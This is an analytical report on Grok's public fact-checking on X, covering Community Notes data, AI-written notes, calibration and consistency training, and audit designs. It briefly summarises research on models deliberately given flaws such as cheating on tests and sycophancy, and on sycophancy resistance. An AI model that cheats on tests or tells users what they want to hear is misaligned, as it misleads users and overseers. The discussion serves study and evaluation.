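The check has limits. Perplexity was told when a post had an image or video but did not see it, so it could not judge whether it was genuine. The agreement rates also leave out the claims Perplexity couldn't resolve, which may be the hardest. And two AI systems that search the same web are like two raters who usually agree, whose agreement Community Notes would give little weight.

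The comparison also shows that a missing note is weak evidence. X displayed a note on 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts were all correct, a displayed note would raise the chance that a post is false from 49% to 81%, but a missing note would lower it only to 47%. An assistant should therefore never cite a missing Community Note as evidence that a post is true.

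### Confirming what is true

Contributors wrote 2,981 notes on these posts saying that the post was not misleading. X displayed none of them, because its software can give helpful status, which a note needs to be displayed, only to notes that call a post misleading. Among the more than 3.1 million notes in X's public data, only two that call a post not misleading have this status, and both date from the 2021 pilot.

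X stopped giving these confirming notes any status in March 2022, after raters often complained that the posts didn't need a note. It later resumed marking some as unhelpful, but not as helpful, and says it plans to let them be marked helpful eventually. The complaint applies less to the posts in this study than to posts nobody doubts, because somebody had asked whether each one was true. Raters called the confirming notes on these posts helpful 60.6% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the critical notes. Those are raw percentages, so some of the notes might still have failed the test of agreement across viewpoints.

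Until it does, Grok can do something for these posts that Community Notes can't. That matters because people can wrongly doubt true things as well as believe false ones. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles that found people worse at recognising true news than false news. They also cite experiments in which efforts to fight misinformation made people trust accurate information less. An assistant that only debunks could add to people's distrust of true information.

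An assistant should confirm a true claim as readily as it refutes a false one. It should require equally good evidence for both, except when confirming a claim would accuse somebody. It shouldn't aim to confirm half of the claims and refute the other half, since tossing a coin would also produce that split.

Professional newsrooms can also confirm most of what they check. Across 39 fact-checking organisations, only 8% of verdicts were "true", but the figure was 73.7% at Wisconsin Watch, which assigns reporters to answer readers' questions. What fact-checkers choose to check evidently has a large effect on how often they confirm it.

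### A verdict or just the context?

A Community Note can appear to contradict Grok without disputing the claim that Grok judged true. X displayed 171 notes on posts that Grok had judged true. Claude sorted them for Wack and Warren, with no human check, and classified 57.3% as calling the central claim false. Another 37.4% did not dispute the claim but objected to its framing, added context, corrected a detail or said that it was out of date. One of these began by saying that "the core story is true". X shows both kinds of note in the same box, under the label "Readers added context", so someone skimming could easily mistake the second kind for a refutation.

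A reply from Grok can have the opposite fault. Imagine a post saying that a city closed 12 libraries last year, which is true, though nine have since reopened in new buildings. "True" by itself lets readers think that the city has 12 fewer libraries. A reply that mentions only the nine reopenings gives them the useful fact but leaves them unsure whether the post was right. It would be better to write:

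> The city did close 12 libraries in 2025, but nine had reopened in new buildings by March 2026 (link to the council's list).

Some of Grok's mixed verdicts could probably be replaced with answers like this. In a sample of 200 posts that Grok had rated mixed, Perplexity could resolve 167, and it found the central claim accurate in 100 of those. Wack and Warren had told it to ignore loose wording and missing context, so this doesn't prove Grok wrong, but it suggests that Grok often answers "mixed" when it could have confirmed the central claim, which the person asking would have liked to hear.

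Grok should give context alone when a post makes no factual claim. If the post says that closing libraries is a disgrace, Grok can give the figures and leave the opinion to the people in the thread. Context is also useful when a claim is still unsettled, provided that Grok says so. But if the evidence settles the claim, Grok should include the verdict, because leaving it out would only avoid annoying somebody.

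### A fast answer that few people see

Bobek and colleagues linked the Grok exchanges they studied from the spring of 2025 to Community Notes data. The exchanges concerned 69,157 posts, and 4.9% of those posts received any note. On 85.7% of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, somebody had called on Grok before the note appeared. The median helpful note arrived 21 hours after the post. Grok therefore usually has to answer without a note to rely on, as it did at first with the fake airport video.

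Grok is much faster than Community Notes, but far fewer people see its answers. The median reply had 44 views, while a displayed note appears under the post itself for everyone who sees the post after that. If a false post has a million views and 30 replies from Grok with 44 views each, the replies total 1,320 views, or about 0.13% of the post's views. Even if all 30 are right, they will hardly slow the post's spread. Miller and colleagues cite research finding that displayed notes do slow it. In one study, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared.

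A small audience also limits the harm from most wrong verdicts. If Grok gets the number of libraries wrong, it misinforms only a few dozen people. But a false accusation can still do serious harm, because a single reader might recognise the name and send a threat.

A correct reply from Grok probably helps mainly the person who asked, and possibly the few others still following the argument. This is useful to them, since they might otherwise wait most of a day for a note that never appears. But the reply's small audience means that it can't replace a public correction, and X therefore shouldn't count millions of replies as equivalent to millions of displayed notes.

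### Did Grok draw people away from Community Notes?

Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou studied whether Grok's arrival reduced activity on Community Notes. According to Indicator's account of their working paper, they used the three months before Grok's introduction to project what activity would have been without it. In the three months afterwards, requests for notes, active contributors, notes written and ratings all fell significantly below the projection.

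Grok may well be part of the reason. Someone who can get an answer in a minute has less reason to request a note, and a contributor may see less point in writing one. But three months is a short period for projecting a trend, and other changes at the same time could have caused some of the fall. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* describes signs of fatigue among contributors and treats Grok as something that could speed up the decline. Renault and his co-authors also saw a large drop in proposed notes and suspected that AI was replacing them, but they said their data did not show that Grok had caused the drop.

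Bobek and colleagues found no significant link between how many times people tagged Grok under a post and whether the post later got a helpful note. This needn't contradict Zhou and Hou, because if contributors lose interest in the whole programme, notes will become rarer on every post, including those where nobody tagged Grok. A better test would be to switch tagging off for a random set of posts and count the notes on them, but only X could do this.

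### AI writes the notes and people rate them

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes. They wrote about 11% of displayed notes that December and 18% in early January, according to Indicator. By May 2026, eight AI contributors were writing half of them. Most of the AI-written notes turned out to come from X itself, although Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's community notes* had described the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. *Briefing*, which DiResta (2026) wrote with Indicator's editors, reports that six accounts run by X produced 55% of all displayed notes in September.

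People still decide which notes appear. Miller and colleagues, who run the programme, say that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. On 42% of the posts with a helpful note in June 2026, no person had proposed one. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* compared 1,614 notes written by AI from outside X with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. According to Miller and colleagues, the AI notes did better than the human average after adjusting for differences in exposure to raters, though the AI was slower.

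X's help page still tells users that notes "do not represent X's viewpoint", which is harder to accept when X's own software writes more than half of them. X can't force a note past the raters, but the raters can only approve notes that have been written. The software prioritizes posts where it predicts a note will win approval. This saves volunteers' time, but it probably also steers the software away from claims like those about Pratt, where agreement is unlikely.

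The writer uses two versions of Grok, and X screens their notes much more carefully than tagged replies, which nobody has to approve. In June 2026 the writer drafted about 240,000 notes. About 40,000 passed automatic checks, and raters approved about 3,600, or 1.5% of the drafts. Many of the others were probably accurate, since a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear and often doesn't get them.

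Some of those checks would suit tagged replies too. X won't let a new AI writer publish notes unless at least 95% of its links work. For posts with pictures or video, another check compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the source. If a note says that the footage is old, the source must show exactly the same footage. That check would probably have caught Grok's reply about the Minab school, which linked to an NBC report with different pictures. The check would sometimes take longer than 59 seconds, but a reply should have a source that supports it, even if finding one makes the reply slower.

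### How to cite a note

When X has displayed a note, Grok should mention it and link to the source the note relies on. It should also say if an AI wrote the note, because X marks AI notes on the rating form and the note's own page, which most readers will never open. If another version of Grok wrote the note, only the raters' approval and the contents of the source are independent of Grok.

Grok must also distinguish displayed notes from proposed ones, such as the draft that wrongly dated MSNBC's "No Kings" footage to 2017. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of the draft circulated and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. About 88% of notes are still waiting for more ratings, so many other drafts could also be mistaken for findings.

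If a post has no displayed note, Grok can tell users how to request one. X already treats questions such as "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a note, and passes them on to the AI writers. If raters later approve a note, Grok should link to it under its earlier replies about the post.

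## Training an assistant for the role

An operator can add some safeguards without changing the model, such as a check that every link works. But a model also has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and give the same answer whether a question is neutral or leading, and it learns to do both mostly in training. Researchers have tested several ways to teach these skills, but most of the experiments used fairly small models and quiz-like questions, so they are better evidence that a method can work than of how well it would work for Grok in an argument.

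### Why rewarding right answers teaches guessing

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, a program scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The usual score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1, while "I can't tell" always scores 0. Because a wrong answer scores no lower than "I can't tell", the model learns to give a verdict however unsure it is.

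In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a penalty for misjudged confidence. Their model gives an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. The penalty, called the Brier score, is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong.

Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.7. If the model states 70%, the penalty averages

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

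If it claims certainty, the penalty averages 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Being too modest also costs more, since stating 50% gives 0.25. For any true chance *p*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²,

which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The model does best by stating its real chance of being right.

A model could avoid the penalty by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prevent this by subtracting the penalty from the usual score of 1 or 0. An honest answer with chance *p* of being right then scores *p*² on average, which is 0.49 for the 70% answer and 0 for the deliberate mistake. Some other penalties, such as a logarithmic one, would not prevent this, because an honest 50% answer would average about −0.19, less than the deliberate mistake's 0.

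The team trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that each required two specific paragraphs to answer. Every question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions the team had removed one or both of the necessary ones, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing. Calibration error here is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on six other question sets |
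|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Usual score | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Usual score minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The penalty barely reduced accuracy. The last column is more relevant for a public referee, because news rarely resembles the training questions. A gap of 0.21 is much better than 0.46, but a model with that gap might give 80% confidence to answers that are right only 59% of the time. A follow-up method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

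This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain, because *p*² is never below zero and so answering never lowers the expected score. The operator has to compare the model's stated confidence with a threshold, which can be higher for accusations than for football transfers. Another option is to reward abstention directly. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.75, the model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% sure. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers. But a single reward gives the model the same threshold for every kind of claim.

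Rewarding abstention can also make the model too timid, because abstaining is an easy way to score. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) proposes adding irrelevant documents to sufficient evidence and still requiring the model to answer. That would suit a bot in cluttered threads. A good abstention should also be useful. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline first and then name the missing information or ask a clarifying question. The reinforcement learning took only about 20 GPU-hours, although the model was very small.

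Better calibration helps the assistant decide whether to settle a claim, but it may do little to help readers judge the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found that rewording explanations to match the model's confidence did not help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, but adding information from outside the model did. Most of the raters were AI models, which the team had compared with 19 students. The result still suggests that a link to a source will help readers more than careful wording about how confident the assistant is.

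### Training on pairs of questions

Consistency training addresses leading questions. The operator writes a neutral question and a leading version of it, records the model's answer to the neutral one, and trains the model to give the same answer to the leading one. The method takes little work because nobody has to write the correct answer.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues tried consistency training at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). In the leading versions of the prompts, the user said they preferred a wrong answer, as in "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The team then tested the models on different multiple-choice questions.

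| Model | Resisted the user's wrong answer | Accuracy on neutral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% before, 79.5% after | 81.4% before, 82.3% after |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% before, 89.2% after | 90.3% before, 89.1% after |

The gain was large for the weaker model and modest for the stronger one, which had less room to improve. It matters that the training answers come from the model itself. Gemini's accuracy on neutral questions fell to 66.4% when the team trained it on old answers from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

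The main risk is that the neutral answer is wrong. In the experiment with five wordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 84% of false claims when asked neutrally. Training it to be perfectly consistent would bring its answers to leading questions up to that level, but it would also leave the model wrong about the other 16% however anyone asked. People could no longer catch those errors by noticing that the model had told somebody else the opposite, and the flip rate would be zero, so it wouldn't reveal them either.

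Africa and Mani tested this danger at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). They applied seven consistency methods to 108 models deliberately given flaws. The training usually reduced some flaws, such as cheating on tests, but made sycophancy worse more often than better. Depending on the method, sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42% of runs. They write that "consistency is not the same as correctness". These models were sycophantic by design, so the result doesn't predict what would happen to an ordinary model. But it suggests that an operator should first discard every pair in which the neutral answer is wrong.

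Even then, the model may learn something cruder than the operator intended. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four versions of consistency training on two small models. All four made the models less likely to follow a user's hint, but correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. Using the right answers as training targets didn't solve this and mostly weakened the training.

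The position of the hint mattered too. In training, every hint came before the question. When the researchers moved the hint to the end of the prompt, two methods removed less than a tenth of the errors it caused. This is a problem for Grok because people often put the pressure at the end, as in "Iran hit it, right?" Training with hints in several positions made the method work for hints at the end too, but on one model it halved the benefit for hints at the start.

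A public referee can ignore a hint such as "I think this is Tehran", because a user's guess is not evidence even when it is correct. But it should not ignore evidence that a user supplies. Grok did so when people sent it footage of the 2017 Los Angeles fire for comparison. The training data therefore also needs pairs in which the user adds a link to an earlier copy of the video and the verdict should change. Gupta and colleagues cite a study that rewarded right answers and made the hints correct half the time. Its models still did well when the hint was right.

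A model can also achieve consistency by saying very little. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) explains that a model rewarded only for an even tone towards both political sides learns to hedge and refuse, while one rewarded only for equal helpfulness learns to back whatever view the user requests. The method therefore uses both rewards. A referee could similarly be consistent by calling every claim "mixed", so the operator should score accuracy as well as consistency.

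### Deciding when to search

An assistant can also use its uncertainty to decide how thoroughly to check a claim. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, measure a model's certainty and consistency before it searches. Certainty is roughly the gap between the probabilities that the model gives to "true" and "false", so probabilities of 0.80 and 0.15 give a certainty of 0.65. To measure consistency, they ask the model to explain the claim first as if it were true, then as if it were false, and check how much the explanations contradict each other. If the claim is that Sydney is Australia's capital, a model that can correctly name the capital will mention Canberra in both explanations.

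| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Answers without searching |
| High | Low | Searches for the points on which its explanations conflict |
| Low | High | Works out what it doesn't know and searches for that |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly and reviews what it finds |

Combining the two measures worked better than asking the model how confident it was. On scientific claims, it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error from about 0.24 to 0.13. On claims that require several documents to check, GPT-4o with this method scored 0.76 out of 1 for identifying false claims, while the best of four rival systems scored 0.68.

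The top row of the table is a bad policy for a public referee. A model can be certain and consistent but out of date, which may be why Grok told people that Mark Carney had never been prime minister of Canada. An assistant should search whenever a claim could depend on recent events, and it needs a source to link to anyway. The method would be more useful for choosing between a quick search and a long one.

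### Using the evidence properly

A good source doesn't help if the model disregards it. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* tested how seven models respond to evidence that conflicts with their answers from memory. Each model first judged claims without evidence. The researchers then showed it genuine evidence if its judgment was wrong, or evidence they had altered to support the wrong verdict if its judgment was right. The table covers claims on which the model had given the same answer from memory every time.

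| Model | Kept a right answer despite altered evidence | Corrected a wrong answer given genuine evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% |

None of these is good enough for a referee, and the models did not handle news well either. The researchers collected 3,995 true claims about events too recent to be in any of the models' training data, and used those that the models got wrong from memory. After reading accurate evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash still got 74% of them wrong. Llama 3 8B got only 3% wrong, but that may just mean it accepts whatever it reads, since altered evidence also misled it easily. A much larger Llama 3 model did better overall in the tests with altered evidence, and the models of late 2026 probably do better still. Training should include both accurate and misleading evidence,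 so that a model corrects a wrong answer after reading a sound report but keeps a correct one when a day-old website contradicts it.

Operators can also use more computing for each ruling. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of doing this on 300 claims. Every system read the same evidence for a claim, so differences in search results could not affect the comparison. The baseline was a small model with 9 billion parameters that judged each claim once. The three methods were a larger model with 27 billion parameters, a majority vote of five readings by the small model, and a "Tribunal". In the Tribunal, two AI roles quote evidence for and against the claim, a third judges what each quotation shows, and ordinary code works out the verdict.

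The last two columns of the table show their results scored by the rule for breaking news, which gives 1 point for a right verdict and 0 for abstaining, and deducts points for each wrong verdict.

| System | Matched the official label | Verdicts given | Wrong verdicts | Score if a mistake costs 1 | Score if a mistake costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 186 | 203 | 50 | 103 | 3 |
| Five votes by the small model | 196 | 212 | 49 | 114 | 16 |
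| Tribunal of small models | 164 | 166 | 36 | 94 | 22 |
| Larger model | 156 | 146 | 28 | 90 | 34 |

By the official labels, voting came first and the larger model last. If each mistake loses three points, the larger model comes first, because it abstained far more often and made fewer mistakes. An operator who chose a model by its share of right answers would therefore pick a less cautious referee. Larger models may not always be more cautious, since Pavlíček and colleagues developed their instructions on the small model and cite a study of question answering that found the opposite pattern.

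Voting produced only ten more correct answers and took about five times as much computation. All five readings agreed on only 200 of the 300 claims, even though only the order of the passages had changed. An operator could have the system search again on the other 100.

The models still did not abstain reliably. When the researchers removed the relevant evidence and left only passages about other claims, the small model ruled on 14% of the claims and the larger one on 7%. A Tribunal rejected the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365. The quotation was genuine but irrelevant, so checking that a quotation exists isn't enough. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence, which are the claims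 on which a referee most needs to abstain.

### Turning an incident into training data

Documented mistakes can be better practice for an assistant than quiz questions. An incident record contains the post, the question, the evidence available at the time and what people later established. The false story that Edward Crabtree disarmed a gunman at Bondi Beach could be one such record, with a separate target answer for each stage of the night.

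| When the user asks | Evidence the model receives | Target verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | An article on a website registered that day | Cannot be determined; the only source is a new website |
| 12.30 a.m. | The article, plus an analyst's post exposing it | Probably false |
| After reliable identification | News reports naming Ahmed al Ahmed | False, with a link to a report |

The target reply for midnight shouldn't name al Ahmed as the hero, even though his identity is now well known. Nothing in the evidence available at midnight identifies him, so training on that reply would teach the model to make claims without evidence. The operator also shouldn't mark a reply as good just because it turned out to be right. Grok, for example, eventually placed the Minab video correctly, but on weak grounds.

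Evidence that emerges after a verdict can help score the model's confidence. Over hundreds of records, verdicts that the model rates 70% likely to be right should be right about 70% of the time, and the Brier penalty can encourage this. A single record can't show whether 70% was a sensible estimate.

Each stage then needs several wordings, such as "Did Edward Crabtree disarm the gunman?", "Crabtree is a hero, right?" and "Tell this idiot Crabtree doesn't exist." Within a stage, all three should get the same verdict. The operator can also vary the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) trains a model on each claim twice, once with the evidence and the right verdict, and once with the evidence removed and abstention as the target. At 12.30 a.m., removing the analyst's post should change the verdict back to "cannot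 be determined", while adding twenty irrelevant posts about the attack should leave it unchanged.

Combining three stages, three wordings and three versions of the evidence gives 27 examples from one night. Because all 27 come from the same incident, a model trained on them may learn mostly details about Edward Crabtree.

### Who labels a contested claim

Someone has to set each target, and one fact-checker's opinion isn't enough, since even professionals often disagree. If 60% of labellers call a claim false and the operator trains on all their labels, the Brier penalty will teach the model to give a 60% probability that it is false. That is reasonable if the labellers disagree because the evidence is thin, but if they split along party lines, the model is only learning to predict their labels.

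Asking labellers a narrower question would help. People who can't agree on whether an election was fair may still agree on whether a particular court document supports a claim about it. Each labeller should see only the evidence available when the assistant was asked, and should answer before seeing anyone else's label. The operator could also require agreement between people who usually disagree, as Community Notes does, but the assistant would then get the least practice on the most disputed claims. For those claims, the target response could set out what each side accepts and which point remains unproven.

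Even the narrow question has no perfect answer. One claim in the study by Pavlíček and colleagues named two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. The official label and the small model's answer both supported the claim, while the larger model abstained. Abstaining was right for a public referee, because the claim accuses named people. Labellers therefore need written rules that require more proof for accusations, and the operator should publish those rules. At xAI, employees shouldn't label claims by or about Musk.

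### Keeping the model from memorising famous cases

A model trained on well-known incidents may learn that the Crabtree story is false without learning to be wary of new websites. It may also have read about the case already. The operator can check for this by asking the model about the claim several times without giving it any evidence. If the model always gets it right, the record tests its memory.

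Changing the details of the case prevents the model from answering from memory. The operator can move the attack to an invented town, rename the hero and write two versions, one in which he is made up and only a single new website names him, and another in which he is real and several established news organisations have interviewed him. The questions are identical, so the model has to read the evidence to get both right.

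Using invented names also avoids teaching the model to withhold information it has. That would happen if the operator removed the evidence about the real Crabtree and rewarded the model for abstaining, but the model has no information about an invented hero.

Journalists mostly write about an assistant's failures, often over viral fakes, and a model trained only on those incidents could learn to call everything fake. That would repeat the mistake Grok made about the Minab video. The training data should also include plenty of ordinary posts that people doubted but that turned out to be true, and cases that Grok handled well, such as the rumour about the Iranian general. The operator should keep some incidents, with all their variants, out of training and use them for testing.

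## Auditing an assistant with documented incidents

An operator that tests its own assistant has an interest in the result, so outsiders need to test it as well. In the summer of 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put false stories to six chatbots, and Full Fact questioned several models before and after publishing its own fact-checks. Indicator's tracker, which began in March, follows the posts that people most often ask Grok to check. Only the tracker covers public replies, because NPR and NewsGuard used private chats and Full Fact used developer interfaces.

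### NPR and NewsGuard's 15 false stories

NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so one question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

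NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it passed three tests. The opening had to give the right answer or challenge the false premise, the body had to analyse the claim or its sources accurately, and the conclusion had to be correct. An answer that passed one or two tests was "muddled", which NPR treated as a kind of failure. On average, the six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise about the monastery.

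Judging the opening separately is a good idea, especially in a thread, where people skim replies and crop screenshots. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it. Meta AI waited until the sixth paragraph to say that it could find no official confirmation.

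Google objected that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. That is a fair reason not to treat three quarters as a chatbot's general accuracy, but people who have just seen a false story are the most likely to ask about it.

A bigger weakness is that every story was false, as in NewsGuard's video test, so a chatbot could do well by denying everything. Abstaining was never the right response either. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) has the same weakness. It tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in January and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. The NPR test was also entirely in English, and asking 30 questions once each doesn't measure how much a chatbot's answers vary by chance.

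### Full Fact's test before and after publication

Full Fact asked ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about fake images, miscaptioned videos and false claims circulating online. It asked again after publishing its articles about them, which tests whether a model's answers reflect new evidence.

The models made dozens of major errors in all. Full Fact lists six mistakes after publication, five of which repeat earlier errors. Grok still said that an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant were real. In the one new error, Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York.

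Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its list. The list also can't show how much Full Fact's articles helped, because some answers would have changed by chance and other newsrooms may have debunked the same claims. To separate these effects, Full Fact could have asked again about similar claims that nobody had checked in the meantime. The models also needed web search to find the new articles, and developers may have to turn search on.

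One entry shows why an audit should score the reason as well as the verdict. Someone had posted real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates with a false caption, and Gemini 3.1 Pro said the footage was AI-generated. An auditor who recorded only whether the model rejected the post would have marked this correct. But calling real footage fake is a serious error, as the case of the Minab school showed.

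Full Fact's daily questions to chatbots are part of a longer project, described in *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, that scores answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Asking every day can catch contradictions that a single round would miss, and the charity's first report found a few clear failures of consistency.

### Indicator's tracker

Mantzarlis launched the tracker on 11 March 2026. For each day, it shows the post that drew the most English-language fact-checks from Grok within 24 hours, along with the number of requests, a sample reply and any Community Note that users attached or proposed. Software classifies Grok's replies as true, false or mixed, mainly from their opening sentences, and displays the most common rating.

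The tracker records what Grok actually posted, so it avoids the problem of unrealistic test conditions. But it doesn't assess whether Grok was right, so it is more a record of incidents than an audit. It also hides contradictions by showing only the most common rating. Grok called the fake airport video real in about a third of its early replies, but if the tracker had covered that video, it would probably have shown only "false". The tracker also has no separate rating for abstention.

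DFRLab audited public replies more thoroughly when it compared hundreds of Grok's answers about that video, but it covered only one incident. The tracker could supply many more. It is a better source of test cases than news stories about Grok's mistakes because it selects posts that people asked about, whether or not Grok got them wrong.

### Building an audit from incidents

An auditor can combine the strengths of these projects by replaying incident records and giving the assistant only the thread and the evidence saved from a particular time. If the assistant could search today's web, it might just find the answer others have since worked out.

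For the airport video, the auditor could save one set of evidence from just before the Community Note appeared and another from just after. Several fact-checkers would see only the saved evidence and decide which verdict it supported. The auditor would then ask about the video in different ways:

- in neutral, hopeful and hostile wording
- in English, Arabic and Persian
- from accounts whose earlier posts support Israel or Iran

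Two sets of evidence bring the total to 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 versions of the question. Language is worth testing even when nobody suspects a translation problem. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

Only the first reply should count towards the main score. Mike Caulfield told NPR that chatbots usually improve when asked to look at the evidence again, but most people who tag Grok do so only once.

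A replay can't test how well an assistant searches, so the auditor should also ask the live bot some questions as news breaks. These questions should leave out accusations against named people, because the bot might confirm one in public and the audit would then have helped spread it.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy given the evidence | Share of answers that match the verdict supported by the saved evidence |
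| Warranted abstention | Share of answers that abstain when the evidence doesn't settle the claim |
| Unwarranted abstention | Share of answers that abstain when the evidence does settle it |
| Agreement between runs | Chance that two answers to the identical question give the same verdict |
| Flip rate | Share of claims on which the most common verdict changes when only the wording changes |
| Error rates by side | Share of true claims called false, and of false claims called true, for each political side |
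| Sources named | Share of answers with a link that supports the verdict |
| Time to correction | Time from the arrival of decisive evidence until nine in ten answers reflect it |

Under the first measure, a lucky guess counts as wrong. The auditor can calculate agreement between runs by squaring the share of each verdict and adding the results. If every reply that didn't endorse the airport video counts as a denial, agreement among the early replies is 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57%. Flip rates for language and for the asker's side work the same way as the flip rate for wording.

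Comparing error rates by side is fairer than counting "false" verdicts, because one side may post more falsehoods. An assistant that makes mistakes at the same rate on claims that suit each side is treating the sides alike, even if it calls more of one side's claims false.

An auditor also has to open the cited links to check whether they support the assistant's claims. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in Google's AI Overviews.

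Here is a sample scorecard for two imaginary assistants, with invented figures. The audit covers 100 incidents, and the saved evidence settles the disputed claim in 60 of them. Half of those 60 claims are true and half are false, and equal numbers suit the left and the right.

| Measure (invented figures) | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy given the evidence | 69% | 81% |
| Right verdict on settled claims | 92% | 80% |
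| Warranted abstention | 35% | 82% |
| Unwarranted abstention | 3% | 14% |
| Agreement between runs | 84% | 91% |
| Flip rate | 15% | 7% |
| True claims called false (suit left / suit right) | 5% / 5% | 2% / 10% |
| False claims called true (suit left / suit right) | 5% / 5% | 6% / 6% |
| Sources named | 38% | 74% |
| Median time to correction | 20 minutes | 3 hours |

B has the higher overall accuracy because it abstains when it should, which makes it the safer choice on the night of an attack. A is better at questions that somebody has already answered. B also seems to reject true claims more often when they favor the political right, which a single overall score would not show.

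### Why more incidents matter more than more repeats

Suppose an auditor asks about one fake video 50 times and the assistant calls it real 31% of the time. The standard error, which is roughly how far the measured rate is likely to be from the true one, is

√(0.31 × 0.69 / 50) = 0.065,

or 6.5 points. The true rate is therefore probably between 18% and 44%. Asking 200 times would halve the error, but the auditor would still have learned about only one video.

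Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, separate these two sources of uncertainty. With *N* incidents and *R* repeats of each, the standard error of the average error rate is

√((*b* + *w*/*R*) / *N*).

Here *b* measures how much the error rate differs between incidents, and *w* measures how much the answers vary by chance within an incident. Repeating the test on the same incidents reduces only the effect of *w*, while adding incidents reduces the effect of both.

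An assistant might be wrong 5% of the time on half of all incidents and 57% of the time on the other half. Its average error rate would again be 31%, with *b* = 0.068 and *w* = 0.146. The table shows what an auditor gets from 500 answers.

| Incidents | Repeats of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 8.4 points |
| 50 | 10 | 4.1 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.1 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.4 points |

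With ten incidents, even unlimited repeats would lower the standard error only from 8.4 points to 8.2.

Tests on other tasks show the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. About 80% of the time, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five, so unlimited repeats would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model. Grok's answers about the airport video varied far more, so repeats would probably help more in an audit of news claims.

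Repeats are also cheap, whereas fact-checkers have to prepare and label every incident. Zhou and colleagues calculate the best number of runs per incident as the square root of *w*/*b* times the cost of an incident divided by the cost of an answer. If an incident costs 100 times as much as an answer, an auditor should run each incident about 15 times on the imaginary assistant above. Measuring agreement between runs requires at least two.

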